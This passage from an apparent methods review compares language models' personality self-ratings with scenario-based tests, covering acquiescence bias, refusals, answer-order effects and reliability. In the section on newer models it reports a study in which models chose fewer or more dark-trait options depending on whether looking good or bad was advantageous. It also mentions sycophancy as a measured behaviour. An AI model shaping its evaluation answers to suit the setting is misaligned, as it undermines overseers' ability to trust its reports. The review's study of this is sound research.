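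For extraversion, the two formats give opposite descriptions of five of the six models, which scored above the midpoint on the BFI and below it on TRAIT. These models leaned towards calling themselves outgoing but recommended the quieter option more often than not. The formats also give opposite descriptions of five models for narcissism. They conflict most often on these two traits, even allowing for the lack of a common unit.

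Averaged over all six models and eight traits, Anthropic-Eval scores differ from the questionnaire scores by 17 points and from TRAIT scores by 16. The largest difference, 23 points, is between TRAIT and the questionnaires it came from. The main divide is therefore probably not between asking models about themselves and giving them situations. If it were, the questionnaires and Anthropic-Eval, which both ask models about themselves, ought to be closer to each other than either is to TRAIT.

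Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 98 for openness on Anthropic-Eval and 54 on the BFI, although both tests measure self-described openness. This 44-point difference is larger than the gap between TRAIT and the BFI on any Big Five trait. Wording probably explains some of it. One of the openness statements in Anthropic-Eval is that unorthodox ideas can sometimes have value, which almost anyone would accept.

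### A model that gave the same answer to everything

Llama-2-7B-chat had some of the largest gaps, including 57 points on Machiavellianism. Its self-ratings can be explained without reference to personality if the model gives the same answer to every statement under a given prompt wording. For example, if it answers "agree" under two wordings and "strongly agree" under the third, its average answer is 4.33, or 83.3 on the 0–100 scale, and each reverse-keyed statement counts as 16.7. A trait's score then depends only on the share of its statements that are reverse-keyed. Agreeableness has five ordinary statements and four reversed ones, so its score would be (5 × 83.3 + 4 × 16.7) / 9 = 53.7.

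The same calculation for the other traits gives:

| Trait | Reverse-keyed statements | Score from a fixed answer | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0 of 9 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| Openness | 2 of 10 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Psychopathy | 2 of 9 | 68.5 | 70.4 |
| Narcissism | 3 of 9 | 61.1 | 61.1 |
| Extraversion | 3 of 8 | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| Neuroticism | 3 of 8 | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| Agreeableness | 4 of 9 | 53.7 | 53.7 |
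| Conscientiousness | 4 of 9 | 53.7 | 53.7 |

Seven of the eight scores match exactly and the eighth is within two points, very likely because Llama-2-7B-chat agreed with practically every statement, whatever it said. The model looks extremely Machiavellian because the SD-3 has no reverse-keyed Machiavellianism statements to offset this agreement. It also has the closest match on extraversion in the comparison, 57.8 on TRAIT and 58.3 on the BFI, which must be a coincidence.

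The other models' scores fit this pattern less closely, but a milder version of the problem is common. In a separate test of eight models, Lee and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, putting disagreement first instead of agreement. On average, the models changed their answers to 62.0% of the BFI statements, compared with 33.5% of TRAIT's Big Five items. Two of the eight changed their answers to every BFI statement under two of the three wordings, as they would if they always picked the same position in the list regardless of its label.

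Lee and colleagues also told models to be high or low on a trait and checked whether the scores moved accordingly. Big Five scores did so in 45.0% of cases on the BFI and 77.5% on TRAIT, and dark triad scores did so in 33.3% of cases on the SD-3 and 83.3% on TRAIT. A questionnaire that often fails to detect the trait level a model was told to show is unlikely to measure the model's default level accurately. For these small models, much of the disagreement between the questionnaires and TRAIT may therefore come from inaccurate questionnaire scores.

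TRAIT's levels aren't always stable either. GPT-3.5 scored 0.4, 0.2 and 28.5 for psychopathy under the three wordings, so its average of about 10 doesn't describe its behaviour under any of them. Its neuroticism scores were 24.2, 25.8 and 59.2. OLMo-7B-instruct, a small open model, scored about 22 for psychopathy under two wordings and 74 under the third. But none of GPT-4's eight trait scores varied by more than about five points.

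### Refused questions

Many chatbots decline to describe themselves. One of the models in Lee and colleagues' refusal test, asked whether it can be mean to others, replied that as an AI it has no personal experiences and so can't be. Across the eight models, these were the refusal rates:

| Test | Free-text reply | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| BFI | 53.9% | 30.8% |
| SD-3 | 45.7% | 27.7% |
| Anthropic-Eval, Big Five | 41.7% | 17.4% |
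| Anthropic-Eval, dark triad | 40.6% | 14.8% |
| TRAIT, Big Five | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| TRAIT, dark triad | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Lee and colleagues suspect that models refuse questionnaire items because the items are introspective, which would explain why the models readily answer TRAIT's requests for advice. *AIPsychoBench*, another test set for language models, also reports high refusal rates when researchers reuse human scales directly.

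Refusals can bias an average because models are unlikely to refuse at random. Suppose a model answers the SD-3 statements about leadership and respect but refuses the ones about revenge and cruelty. Averaging its answers would give a dark triad score based on the milder statements, which we would then compare with a scenario score based on nearly all of TRAIT's items. The average would not show how many statements the model refused, even if it refused half of them.

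The averages in the six-model comparison don't seem to have this fault. The BFI's nine agreeableness statements, each asked with three prompt wordings, give 27 answers. Each is worth 0 to 4 points after the 1-to-5 scale is shifted to start at zero, so a complete set has a maximum of 108 points. GPT-4's score of 82.41 is 89 out of 108 as a percentage. All 48 questionnaire scores in the comparison match a whole number of points from a complete set of answers. Lee and colleagues probably took the most probable option as the answer, as they did for TRAIT. This method gives an answer even if the model would have refused in free text.

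Using the model's most probable letter fills in missing answers, but if the model would normally refuse to rate a statement, that letter may reflect a bias toward the letter itself more than agreement or disagreement with the statement. The questionnaire score then combines answers the model would have given with answers the researchers extracted, while the scenario score contains hardly any extracted answers.

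Refusals can't be the whole explanation, though. GPT-3.5 refused none of the BFI or SD-3 statements under any of the three wordings, yet it scored more than 40 points higher on the SD-3 than on TRAIT for each of the three dark traits.

### Extraversion in free-text answers

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying AI Psychology*, compared self-ratings with free-text answers instead of multiple-choice advice. They gave nine models the BFI and five vignettes (short descriptions of realistic situations), one for each Big Five trait. GPT-4 and Llama3-70B rated how strongly each vignette answer showed the trait, from 1 to 5, and the score was the average of their ratings.

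Their main example is Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model from Mistral. It scored 2 out of 5 for extraversion on the BFI questionnaire, which would suggest it is reserved, but 5 out of 5 on the vignette.

The two scores are less comparable than their shared 1-to-5 scale suggests. The 2 is an average of eight self-ratings, while the 5 is a judgment about how the model handled one situation. A different situation might have produced a different score, as TRAIT's split results for extraversion suggest. The two raters agreed closely (a weighted kappa of .86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), so a careless rating is unlikely. But both raters are language models, and they could agree because they both mistake a chatbot's usual friendliness for extraversion. GPT-4 was also one of the nine models tested, so it rated its own replies as well as the other models'.

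The vignette gave Mixtral much higher extraversion than the BFI did, whereas TRAIT gave all six of Lee and colleagues' models lower extraversion than the BFI did, by an average of 18 points. The difference could come from the model, since Mixtral wasn't among the six, or from the task, since recommending a quiet evening and writing a lively reply about a party are different behaviours. Either way, models don't always rate themselves as more extraverted than they act.

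Li, Huang and colleagues also told the models to play someone with a strong form of each trait. With the most detailed of these prompts, all the vignette scores rose to nearly 5, and Mixtral's neuroticism score went from 2 to 5. Both formats responded strongly to such instructions, so a clear instruction can push the two kinds of score in the same direction. This doesn't show that the scores agree when the model has no assigned role. Mixtral's extraversion score on the vignettes was already 5 without any instruction, so the test couldn't have recorded an increase on that trait.

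The BFI answers may have been part of the problem here too. Mixtral and GPT-4 answered statements about the same trait less consistently than some of the other models, especially for openness. Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B were about as consistent as people. Their self-ratings aren't necessarily better, since consistency within a trait shows only that the answers agree with each other.

### Newer models

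All the models in these two comparisons date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them several times. The results show how the two formats' scores differed in those older models, but figures such as GPT-4's 54.6 for narcissism can't be assumed to hold for current chatbots. More recent studies cover either the scenario scores or the self-ratings, but not both.

In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) gave TRAIT's scenario-based dark triad items to seven models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.3. In the baseline condition, they told the models that their answers were private and that no one would judge them. In other conditions, they presented the test as part of a job application or a court case in which looking good, or looking bad, would be to the models' advantage.

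Most models chose fewer dark options when looking good would help and more when looking bad would help. The changes were largest for Machiavellianism and narcissism, and smaller and more mixed for psychopathy. The job setting generally had a larger effect than the legal one, and openly telling the models to look bad had a much larger effect than implying it. Popa and colleagues call the baseline a "self-assessment", but its items are scenarios, so the scores are not self-ratings like those from the BFI or SD-3.

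Newer models' trait scores on scenario tests therefore still depend on the setting, and switching from a questionnaire to scenarios doesn't remove the incentive to make a good impression. The results also suggest that these models' dark triad scores weren't all at the bottom of the scale, since most of the scores could still go down. Both tests need the same framing if their levels are to be compared. If a researcher introduced the SD-3 as a job assessment and gave TRAIT without an introduction, the gap between the scores would partly reflect the difference in introductions.

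*Personality Without Persons?* (2026) reports that differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in Big Five questionnaire scores. Four of the five traits were also nearly indistinguishable, with correlations of at least .92 between them. If these results are typical of current models, a table of their self-ratings contains less information than it appears to.

The same study found that the original human-written statements didn't cover the traits adequately for language models, but that statements adapted for the models could. Better wording might reduce some of the gaps in Lee and colleagues' data, especially where a statement assumes that the respondent lives a human life. It wouldn't necessarily make the trait levels match those from TRAIT, whose scenarios came from the original statements.

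Contreras tested newer models with both formats, but the scenarios didn't cover the Big Five, so they give no Big Five trait levels to compare with each model's BFI score.

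## Scenarios written from the same statements the model rated

TRAIT's scenarios sometimes differ a lot from the questionnaire statements they were based on. A model could agree that it "is outgoing, sociable" and recommend staying home to work instead of going to an exclusive show without contradicting itself. Some of the gaps between TRAIT and its source questionnaires may therefore come from differences in content rather than format.

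To test whether the two formats give a model the same trait scores, researchers can write scenarios for each questionnaire statement, have people check that every scenario fits its statement, and compare the model's rating of the statement with its responses to the scenarios.

### An early test with 180 pairs

Ai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Is Self-knowledge and Action Consistent or Not*, took 180 statements from three personality questionnaires, including the BFI. For each statement, 16 people each described a situation from their own lives with two possible actions, one that fitted the statement and one that contradicted it. The researchers condensed these into one scenario per statement, and ten reviewers checked the pairs of statements and scenarios.

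Both formats used a scale from 1 to 7. In the scenarios, 1 meant the first action applied to the model completely and 7 meant the second did, so the models were choosing for themselves rather than advising a user. Ai and colleagues tried 12 models but kept five, dropping those that gave unusable answers, such as the same number for every statement, or answered related statements too inconsistently. This screening should have removed models like Llama-2-7B-chat, which seems to have agreed with everything on the BFI.

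| Respondent | Spearman correlation across statements | Pairs at most one point apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | .56 | 79% |
| ChatGLM3 | .23 | 47% |
| GPT-3.5 | .19 | 51% |
| Vicuna-13B | .07 | 53% |
| Vicuna-33B | .06 | 52% |
| Average of the five models | .22 | 57% |
| Average of 16 people | .78 | 85% |
| Lowest of the 16 people | .66 | 74% |

These correlations measure agreement on individual statements. By this measure, all 16 people were more consistent than any of the models. GPT-4 came fairly close, and it was within the human range for pairs at most one point apart.

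The human average of .78 is probably high partly because the scenarios repeat the statements so closely. For instance, "You shirk your duties" became a choice between taking responsibility and shirking it when someone points out a mistake. Anyone who has just disagreed with the statement only has to give the same answer again. This similarity also makes the near-zero correlations for the two Vicuna models more surprising.

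GPT-4's correlation of .56 is hard to interpret because it pools all 180 statements, flattering and unflattering. A model that accepts "You complete tasks successfully", rejects "You waste your time" and always picks the admirable action will get a high correlation without having any particular personality. For the weaker models, the problem is the order of the actions. In all eight examples that Ai and colleagues print, the action that fits the statement comes second, and they did not swap the order as Lee and colleagues did for TRAIT. A model that favours one position would give scenario answers that have little to do with the content.

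### Turning self-descriptions into advice

Taubenfeld and colleagues built a much larger matched test in 2026, with realistic dilemmas and free-text replies. Their four traits come from research on emotional intelligence rather than the Big Five. Empathy includes considering other people's perspectives and needs. Emotion regulation covers reframing stressful thoughts and limiting displays of emotion. Assertiveness involves setting boundaries and challenging authority, and impulsiveness involves acting without thinking or putting the present ahead of the future.

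The researchers collected 332 statements from published questionnaires and kept 260 after removing duplicates and filler questions. They then reworded the statements as general advice. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that people who are upset at someone try to put themselves in that person's shoes.

The rewording removes an ambiguity. Suppose a user asks whether to help a friend study or get some sleep before an exam. A model that "puts itself in another's shoes" might recommend sleep for the tired user's sake or helping for the friend's sake. The reworded statement specifies whose perspective the user should take, so only one of the two actions fits it.

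Some statements can't become advice because they describe things nobody can recommend, such as sweating when anxious or being able to tell when people are lying. Google's Gemini 3 Pro made a first selection, the researchers reviewed all 260 results by hand, and 155 statements remained.

Gemini 3 then wrote 16 scenarios for each statement, 2,480 in total. Each had to be a natural request for advice, at most four sentences long, that posed a hard choice between two plausible actions and didn't mention the statement. In some scenarios, Gemini had to arrange the details so that people would prefer the action that fits the statement, and in others so that they would prefer the opposite. In the rest, neither action was supposed to be clearly better.

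Three people checked whether each scenario contained a real dilemma, whether the two actions gave opposite evidence about the statement, and whether the action labelled as fitting the statement did fit it. One objection was enough to remove a scenario, which left 2,262.

To test the raters, Taubenfeld and colleagues gave them 100 scenarios paired with the wrong statements. The rejection rate rose from 8% to 87%, and the researchers found that the remaining 13% happened to fit their new statements. This is stronger evidence of matching content than TRAIT has, because these raters judged the options against a specific statement, not just a broad trait.

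### One statement from rating to score

The raters' instructions include the statement "I recommend that a person should be future oriented." In the matching scenario, a user has enough savings either to put as much as possible into a pension for a few years or to spend a year travelling while still young and healthy. Recommending the pension fits the statement, and recommending travelling contradicts it.

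Impulsiveness includes putting the present first, so this statement is reverse-keyed. If a model rates its agreement at 6 out of 7, its impulsiveness rating is 8 − 6 = 2, or 16.7 on a scale from 0 to 100. The model then answers the user's question 20 times, and the judge model classifies 14 replies as recommending the year off and 6 as recommending investing. The scenario's impulsiveness score is 14/20, or 70%.

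We then repeat this for the other scenarios written from the statement. If their average is 60%, the statement has a scenario score of 60% alongside its self-rating of 2. We average each score over all the impulsiveness statements to get the model's two trait scores.

The scenario about saving carefully for a year abroad fits its statement well. A high score on it means that the model favors experiences now over money later, not that it gives reckless advice, because saving this way isn't impulsive in the everyday sense.

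### Low self-ratings and impulsive advice

All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint of 4 on impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time in scenarios that divided people. This is the clearest disagreement in the results, and the only one that Taubenfeld and colleagues describe for a particular trait. They plot the same comparison for empathy, emotion regulation and assertiveness but don't discuss each trait separately.

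The disagreement looks larger than it is because the two midpoints aren't equivalent. Gemini was instructed to make both options plausible, so a sensible adviser could easily recommend the impulsive one in half the scenarios.

People's choices are a better reference point than 50%. For each scenario, ten people from a pool of 550, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom, picked the preferable action. Overall, they chose the impulsive action about 42% of the time, the empathetic action also about 42%, the action showing emotion regulation 48%, and the assertive action 49%. A model that matched people exactly would score below 50% on all four traits, but that wouldn't mean it lacked empathy.

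We can't just subtract 42% from the models' scores, though, because the main comparison with self-ratings leaves out the scenarios on which people agreed. It keeps only those where 35% to 65% of people supported the impulsive action, and average support in these may well be closer to 50%. A model that scores 55% on them might be slightly more impulsive than people, or no different.

The examples that Taubenfeld and colleagues print also include one model that was quicker than people to recommend acting and one that was slower. In the first, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people advised waiting, but xAI's Grok 4 recommended booking. In the second, a colleague is spreading lies about the user's work. 80% of people wanted the user to confront the colleague immediately, but Gemini 3 Flash advised letting it go.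 The main comparison with self-ratings excluded both scenarios because people agreed too strongly on them.

### Why the main comparison uses only divided scenarios

Taubenfeld and colleagues kept scenarios in which fewer than 70% of people preferred the same action. They reasoned that a scenario with an obviously right answer reveals little about a model's own tendencies. For example, a model might generally recommend seeing the other person's side but advise against it when that person's view is harmful. This would count as a contradiction even though it would be good judgment.

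The researchers repeated the comparison with all the scenarios, because selecting scenarios after the fact can produce a spurious result. The relationship between self-ratings and recommendations was even weaker, so the filter didn't cause the mismatch.

The way Gemini wrote the scenarios may explain why the relationship weakened. Suppose the social norm favours the action that fits a statement in 5 of its 16 scenarios, favours the opposite action in 5, and leaves 6 open. A model that always follows the norm will act in line with the statement in the first 5 and against it in the second 5, however it rated the statement. Only the 6 open scenarios can change its score, which must fall between 5/16 (31%) and 11/16 (69%). The other ten mainly dilute the differences that a self-rating could predict.

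Filtering might still affect the level of impulsiveness. If people chose the impulsive action about half the time in the divided scenarios, they must have chosen it less than 42% of the time in the ones the filter removed. The larger models usually follow a strong human consensus, so with all the scenarios included they would probably look more cautious and score closer to their low self-ratings.

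Ten raters are also too few to tell reliably which scenarios divide people. If 80% of the population preferred one action, ten raters would still split 6–4 or more evenly about 12% of the time, and the scenario would count as divided. If the population were evenly split, ten raters would show a majority of at least 7–3 about 34% of the time, and the scenario would drop out.

### A seven-point rating and a forced choice

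Taubenfeld and colleagues made the models choose one action in each scenario. They read some of the non-committal replies that models give without this instruction and found that the model often still leaned one way, which a user could bring out by asking. They forced a choice because they could not reliably detect this leaning automatically.

This choice is reasonable, but it makes the two formats less alike. A model can express a mild preference on a seven-point scale by answering 3 or 5, but in a scenario it has to choose one action. Even when people were evenly split, on average more than 91% of a model's 20 replies recommended the same action. A scenario score of 55% therefore mostly reflects a mix of scenarios where the model nearly always recommended the impulsive action and others where it almost never did.

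The self-ratings are also limited because the models rated the reworded statements. Agreeing that people should be future oriented is different from agreeing with "I am future oriented", so the results don't directly test the published questionnaires. The rewording does make the test fairer in one respect, since both scores now concern advice, a match that the BFI and TRAIT lack.

General advice is also easy to agree with. Almost anyone would agree that people should think before acting, and the statement doesn't mention any downside. The scenarios add one, such as losing the cheap trip or never taking the year abroad. A model can agree with the rule and still make many exceptions, just as someone can believe in saving money and often recommend spending it.

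Taubenfeld and colleagues don't print the prompt they used for the self-ratings. Its details could matter, since reversing the answer options changed many of the models' BFI answers in Lee and colleagues' test.

### The order of the 25 models

Taubenfeld and colleagues report that self-ratings often failed to predict how the models ranked on a given trait. They show this in scatter plots with one point per model and give no correlation coefficients.

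Without a coefficient, it's hard to know how bad the failure is, because "often fails to predict the order" would be a fair description of a correlation of .5, .4 or zero. A correlation of .5 would be ordinary between a questionnaire and a scenario test in people. Even then, if scores were roughly normal and we picked two models at random, the one with the higher self-rating would have the lower scenario score about a third of the time. At a correlation of .4, this would happen for 37% of pairs.

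The plots are harder to interpret because the 25 models range from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro down to a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters. Models below 25 billion parameters often did little better than chance at matching a strong human consensus, so their scenario scores may reflect a misunderstanding of the dilemmas. If their self-ratings are also mostly noise, including these models would hide a relationship that exists among the larger ones. Including them could also create a relationship if small models differed from large ones on both measures for reasons unrelated to the trait.

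The large models gave similar advice. When the researchers took one reply from each of ten large models, an average of at least 83% of the replies recommended the same action, even in scenarios that split people evenly. This leaves less variation for a self-rating to predict, but the models' average scores on divided scenarios still differed substantially, even among the leading models.

In their paper, Taubenfeld and colleagues call self-reported values poor predictors of recommendations. They are more cautious in their April 2026 summary for Google's research blog, where they write that the analysis suggests "potential limitations" of self-reports and that settling the debate is beyond the scope of their work. The cautious wording fits the evidence better, at least for the ranking of the models, because the plots alone don't show whether the relationship is weak or moderate.

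### Statements within a single model

The matched design is most useful for comparing ratings and behavior statement by statement. If a model agrees more strongly with one piece of advice than another, it ought to follow the first more often in the scenarios. Taubenfeld and colleagues plotted ratings against behavior for every model, with one point per statement, and found no consistent relationship. For several traits the trend was negative, meaning that models tended to follow a statement less often when they had rated it higher. Again they give plots but no coefficients, and their text doesn't name the traits with negative trends.

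They warn against reading the negative trends as a stable reversal and treat them as a sign that the ratings don't predict behaviour. This seems right. With 155 statements across four traits, each trait has about 39. If the true correlation were zero, the observed correlation would fall within about ±.32 in 95% of cases, and half of all trends would slope downwards by chance.

The 25 sets of plots are not 25 independent tests either, because every model answered the same scenarios. If Gemini happened to write unusually appealing alternatives to "think before acting", most models would recommend acting quickly, and that one statement would lower the trends for all of them.

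A small number of scenarios per statement also weakens the correlation. Suppose 6 of a statement's scenarios survive the filter and a model firmly picks one side in each. If its true rate of support is 50%, its score on 6 scenarios has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. If the true rates for different statements have a standard deviation of 15 points, the reliability of the scenario scores is

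15² / (15² + 20²) = 225 / 625 = .36

and even a perfectly accurate self-rating would correlate with them at only √.36, or .60. With 15 scenarios per statement the standard error falls to 13 points and the ceiling rises to about .76. The 15-point spread is an assumption, but noise of this size would make a moderate relationship difficult to see in a plot of 39 points. It would not turn a strong positive relationship into a negative one.

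### Are people more consistent?

Taubenfeld and colleagues asked people to choose actions but not to rate the statements, so their data can't show whether people contradict themselves as much as the models do. Ai and colleagues' results suggest that people are far more consistent than the models, but their scenarios were close to paraphrases of the statements.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on more realistic dilemmas, though it measured values instead of personality traits. Ten models and 47 people completed a questionnaire about ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. They also answered multiple-choice questions based on Reddit posts in which users asked for advice. Each question offered four actions, each reflecting a different value, and a value's scenario score was the percentage of times the respondent chose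 it.

Across the ten values, the questionnaire and scenario scores correlated at .32 for the models and .41 for the people. With only ten values, this difference is too small to mean much. When a scenario was repeated with its options in a new order, the people gave the same answer 69% of the time.

Huang and colleagues did not write their scenarios from the questionnaire's statements, so the difference in content could explain some of the low correlation in both groups. Their result still makes it doubtful that the contrast in Ai and colleagues' study, .78 for people and .22 for models, would hold for real dilemmas. People seem to follow their general statements closely when the scenario nearly repeats them, but much less closely when several good things compete, as they do in Taubenfeld and colleagues' scenarios.

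### Statements about one specific behaviour

Even after rewording, "people should be future oriented" is broad, and the savings scenario is only one of many cases it covers. A rating of a narrower statement might predict behaviour better. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested this with questions that name the behaviour and its setting, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game. They compared how well the answers to these questions and Big Five ratings predicted what 11 models did in four tasks.

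Their correlations measure something different from rank or statement-level agreement. They ran each model about 54 times per task with different random seeds, system prompts and sampling settings, and checked whether the runs with higher self-ratings were also the runs with more of the behaviour. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the specific ratings worked fairly well for three tasks:

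| Task | Specific ratings | Best Big Five trait |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .06 to .07 |
| Sycophancy (giving in to social pressure) | .47 | .06 to .07 |
| Risk-taking in the card game | .22 | .06 to .07 |

The Big Five correlations were too small to distinguish from zero. On the fourth task, a test of implicit bias, the specific ratings correlated at −.59 with behaviour, so models gave more stereotyped answers in the runs where they stated a stronger intention to avoid bias. The correlation also differed widely between models, averaging .75 over the tasks for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

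The model's own ratings were in its context during these tasks, so it may have matched its behavior to them. When Kocielnik and colleagues moved the questions and the task into separate conversations, the relationship between ratings and behavior collapsed for sycophancy but remained for honesty and implicit bias. Taubenfeld and colleagues gave each scenario as a single message, so their models had no earlier ratings to match. Most people also ask for advice without first giving the model a questionnaire.

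## Do both formats put models in the same order?

A questionnaire could get every trait level wrong and still rank models correctly, and someone choosing between two chatbots often needs only the ranking. Taubenfeld and colleagues plotted the order of 25 models in both formats but gave no coefficients. Lee and colleagues compared only six models, a sample so small that a true correlation of zero can produce sample values anywhere within ±.81. Contreras tested 25 models and found a correlation between the formats of −.067, averaged over 12 traits.

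### One trait in two formats

Contreras's 12 traits are habits that researchers had already described in chatbots: agreeing with users, following instructions to the letter, confidence, refusing, verbosity, hedging, originality, dwelling on worst cases, apologising, taking initiative, warmth and self-disclosure. Each trait has 20 Likert statements, about half reverse-keyed, and five scenarios. In March 2026, 25 models from 17 developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each answered all 300 items 30 times.

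Here are four of the verbosity statements, in shortened wording, with invented answers:

| Statement | Answer | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| I give more background than the user asked for | 3 | 3 |
| I often start with a preamble | 2 | 2 |
| I match my length to the question (reverse-keyed) | 5 | 1 |
| I give the shortest complete answer (reverse-keyed) | 4 | 2 |

This model averages 2 out of 5, so it describes itself as fairly concise. Now suppose that in one scenario, also invented, a user asks for three bullet points on the benefits of cycling to work, and the model has four options:

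1. Give three bullet points and stop.
2. Give three bullet points and a sentence of context.
3. Give three bullet points and a paragraph of background.
4. Give three bullet points, the background, and an offer to cover related topics.

If the model picks option 3 in 18 runs and option 4 in the other 12, it scores (18 × 3 + 12 × 4) / 30 = 3.4 out of 4. Its answers were long, although its self-description was that it is concise.

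One such mismatch shows only a difference in level. To compare how the two formats rank models on verbosity, we average each model's scores on the 20 statements and, separately, on the five scenarios, then correlate the 25 resulting pairs. Contreras did this for all 12 dimensions and got an average correlation of −.067. At that correlation, with roughly normal scores, the model with the higher self-rating would also have the higher scenario score in about 48% of pairs of models, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. In people, the correlation between the two formats is typically around .5.

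Contreras treats the scenarios as a second kind of self-report, because the prompt asks which response the model would be most likely to give. The −.067 therefore reflects disagreement between two kinds of self-report, and neither measures what the model does with users.

The result also doesn't settle the question for the Big Five, because Contreras wrote these items about chatbot habits. Being agreeable might be easier or harder to recognise in both formats than a habit like dwelling on worst cases.

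### What the average could hide

Contreras reports the average but not the 12 correlations behind it. If verbosity had a correlation of .60 and the other 11 dimensions averaged −.13, the average would still be about −.067. Six correlations of .50 and six of −.63 would give nearly the same average, though that split would suggest a scoring error in some scenarios. The study's data release includes the scenario items, so other researchers can calculate each correlation.

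The average is also uncertain. With 25 models and a true correlation of zero, each correlation has a standard error of about .20. If the 12 correlations were independent, their average would have a standard error of .20/√12, or about .06, and the 95% interval around −.067 would run from −.18 to .05. But all 12 come from the same models, so their errors are correlated. For two dimensions, the correlation between the errors is roughly the dimensions' correlation in the questionnaire times their correlation in the scenarios. If these were .5 and .4 for every pair, the errors would correlate at .20, and the interval would widen to about −.27 to .14. If the errors correlated at .50, the upper end of the interval would reach .23.

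The overlap probably isn't that large. Contreras also averaged five correlations between self-ratings and human ratings across these models, and reports a bootstrap interval of −.07 to .18 for that average. Five independent correlations would normally give a wider interval.

Noise in the scores is a more serious worry, since five scenarios make a short test. Contreras doesn't report the reliability of the scenario scores or of the 12 Likert scores, so we have to assume some values. The table applies Spearman's ceiling to three possible true correlations:

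| Likert reliability | Scenario reliability | Ceiling | Expected if true value is .8 | If .5 | If .3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .90 | .60 | .73 | .59 | .37 | .22 |
| .90 | .40 | .60 | .48 | .30 | .18 |
| .90 | .20 | .42 | .34 | .21 | .13 |
| .40 | .60 | .49 | .39 | .24 | .15 |
| .40 | .40 | .40 | .32 | .20 | .12 |
| .40 | .20 | .28 | .23 | .14 | .08 |

If the upper limit of the interval is .14, a true correlation of .8 doesn't fit any row. With a Likert reliability of .90, it would fit only if the scenarios had a reliability of about .03, which would make their scores almost pure noise. A true correlation of .5 fits only the bottom row. A true correlation of .3 fits half of the rows, so the study can't rule out a weak relationship. If the upper limit is .23 instead, .5 fits three rows and .8 barely fits the bottom one.

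The BFI's reliabilities give some idea of which rows are realistic. Across the same 25 models, Contreras reports .63 for the nine agreeableness items and .80 for the eight neuroticism items. With five items that correlated equally strongly, the reliabilities would be about .49 for agreeableness and .71 for neuroticism. The scenarios may be less reliable, because each describes a single situation, but .20 would be low even for five items.

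Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure for scenarios in *Your LLM, Your Style*, but it compares scores within each model rather than between models. They wrote 3,200 scenarios for 20 behaviours, such as organisation and financial risk-taking, and split each behaviour's scenarios in half. Each half gave a model 20 scores, and the two sets correlated at .93 on average. This correlation would be high if every model favoured organised options and avoided unethical ones, even if the two halves ranked the models quite differently. They also compared the scenarios with questionnaires on the same 20 behaviours and found an average gap of 22.7 points, almost the same as the 23 points between TRAIT and its source questionnaires. The gap is a difference in score levels, so it doesn't show whether the models kept their order.

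### Models that agree with opposite statements

The self-ratings may rank the models by something other than the trait. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a Big Five questionnaire with 300 statements, roughly half of them reverse-keyed. An anxious person agrees with "I worry about things" and disagrees with the reverse-keyed "I keep my cool". Among 20,993 people, average agreement with the ordinary statements therefore correlated negatively with average agreement with the reverse-keyed ones, at −.69 to −.82 depending on the trait. Among the models, the correlations were positive, from .61 to .81, meaning that models that agreed more with statements of a trait also agreed more with statements of its opposite.

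Meyer and colleagues attribute 81% to 90% of the differences between models to this general lean towards one end of the scale, compared with 9% to 16% of the differences between people. Larger open models were only slightly less affected than smaller ones. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones but more biased than the average person.

Their model of an answer shows how this changes a ranking. If θ is the respondent's trait level, b is the lean towards agreement, and p is the share of reverse-keyed statements, the expected score is

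θ + (1 − 2p)b

Suppose model A has a trait level of 3.2 and a lean toward agreeing of +0.6, and model B has a trait level of 3.5 and a lean of −0.2. With no reverse-keyed statements, A scores 3.8 and B scores 3.3, which puts them in the wrong order. If half the statements are reverse-keyed, the lean cancels out and the scores are 3.2 and 3.5. The SD-3's Machiavellianism scale has no reverse-keyed statements, so a ranking of models on it may largely reflect how readily they agree.

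In Contreras's 12 dimensions, the lean should mostly cancel. That improves accuracy, but it also removes a large source of consistent differences between models, which can lower reliability. The results for individual statements suggest this matters. One compliance statement describes treating instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification, and another describes doing what the user asks and adding nothing. These are close to opposites, but in Contreras's factor analysis, models that agreed more with one tended to agree more with the other. A compliance score that averages them may have little consistent variation left, which may explain the Likert reliability of .40 in the table.

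A general readiness to agree can also raise reliability. Contreras found a reliability of only .17 for all eight BFI extraversion items, compared with .93 for the five that aren't reverse-scored. Those five may be better measures of extraversion in a chatbot, but a readiness to agree would also make the answers to them correlate. High reliability therefore doesn't show that a self-rating ranks models by their extraversion.

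### What people saw in the models' answers

Contreras also collected human ratings of the models' answers, a third measure that helps when the two scores disagree because it depends on neither. The models answered 20 ordinary requests, such as saying when the Roman Empire fell, five times each. Then 151 people rated a sample of 300 of the 2,500 answers, giving 906 sets of ratings on five traits that the factor analysis had found in the Likert statements. For verbosity, they judged whether the AI had provided more information than the user asked for.

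The five Likert scales were highly reliable, at .93 to .97, but they predicted the human ratings poorly:

| Trait | Reliability of human ratings | Correlation with self-rating | Corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | .31 | .40 | .71 |
| Responsiveness | .47 | .18 | .26 |
| Boldness | .50 | .10 | .14 |
| Deference | .31 | −.10 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | .62 | −.14 | −.18 |

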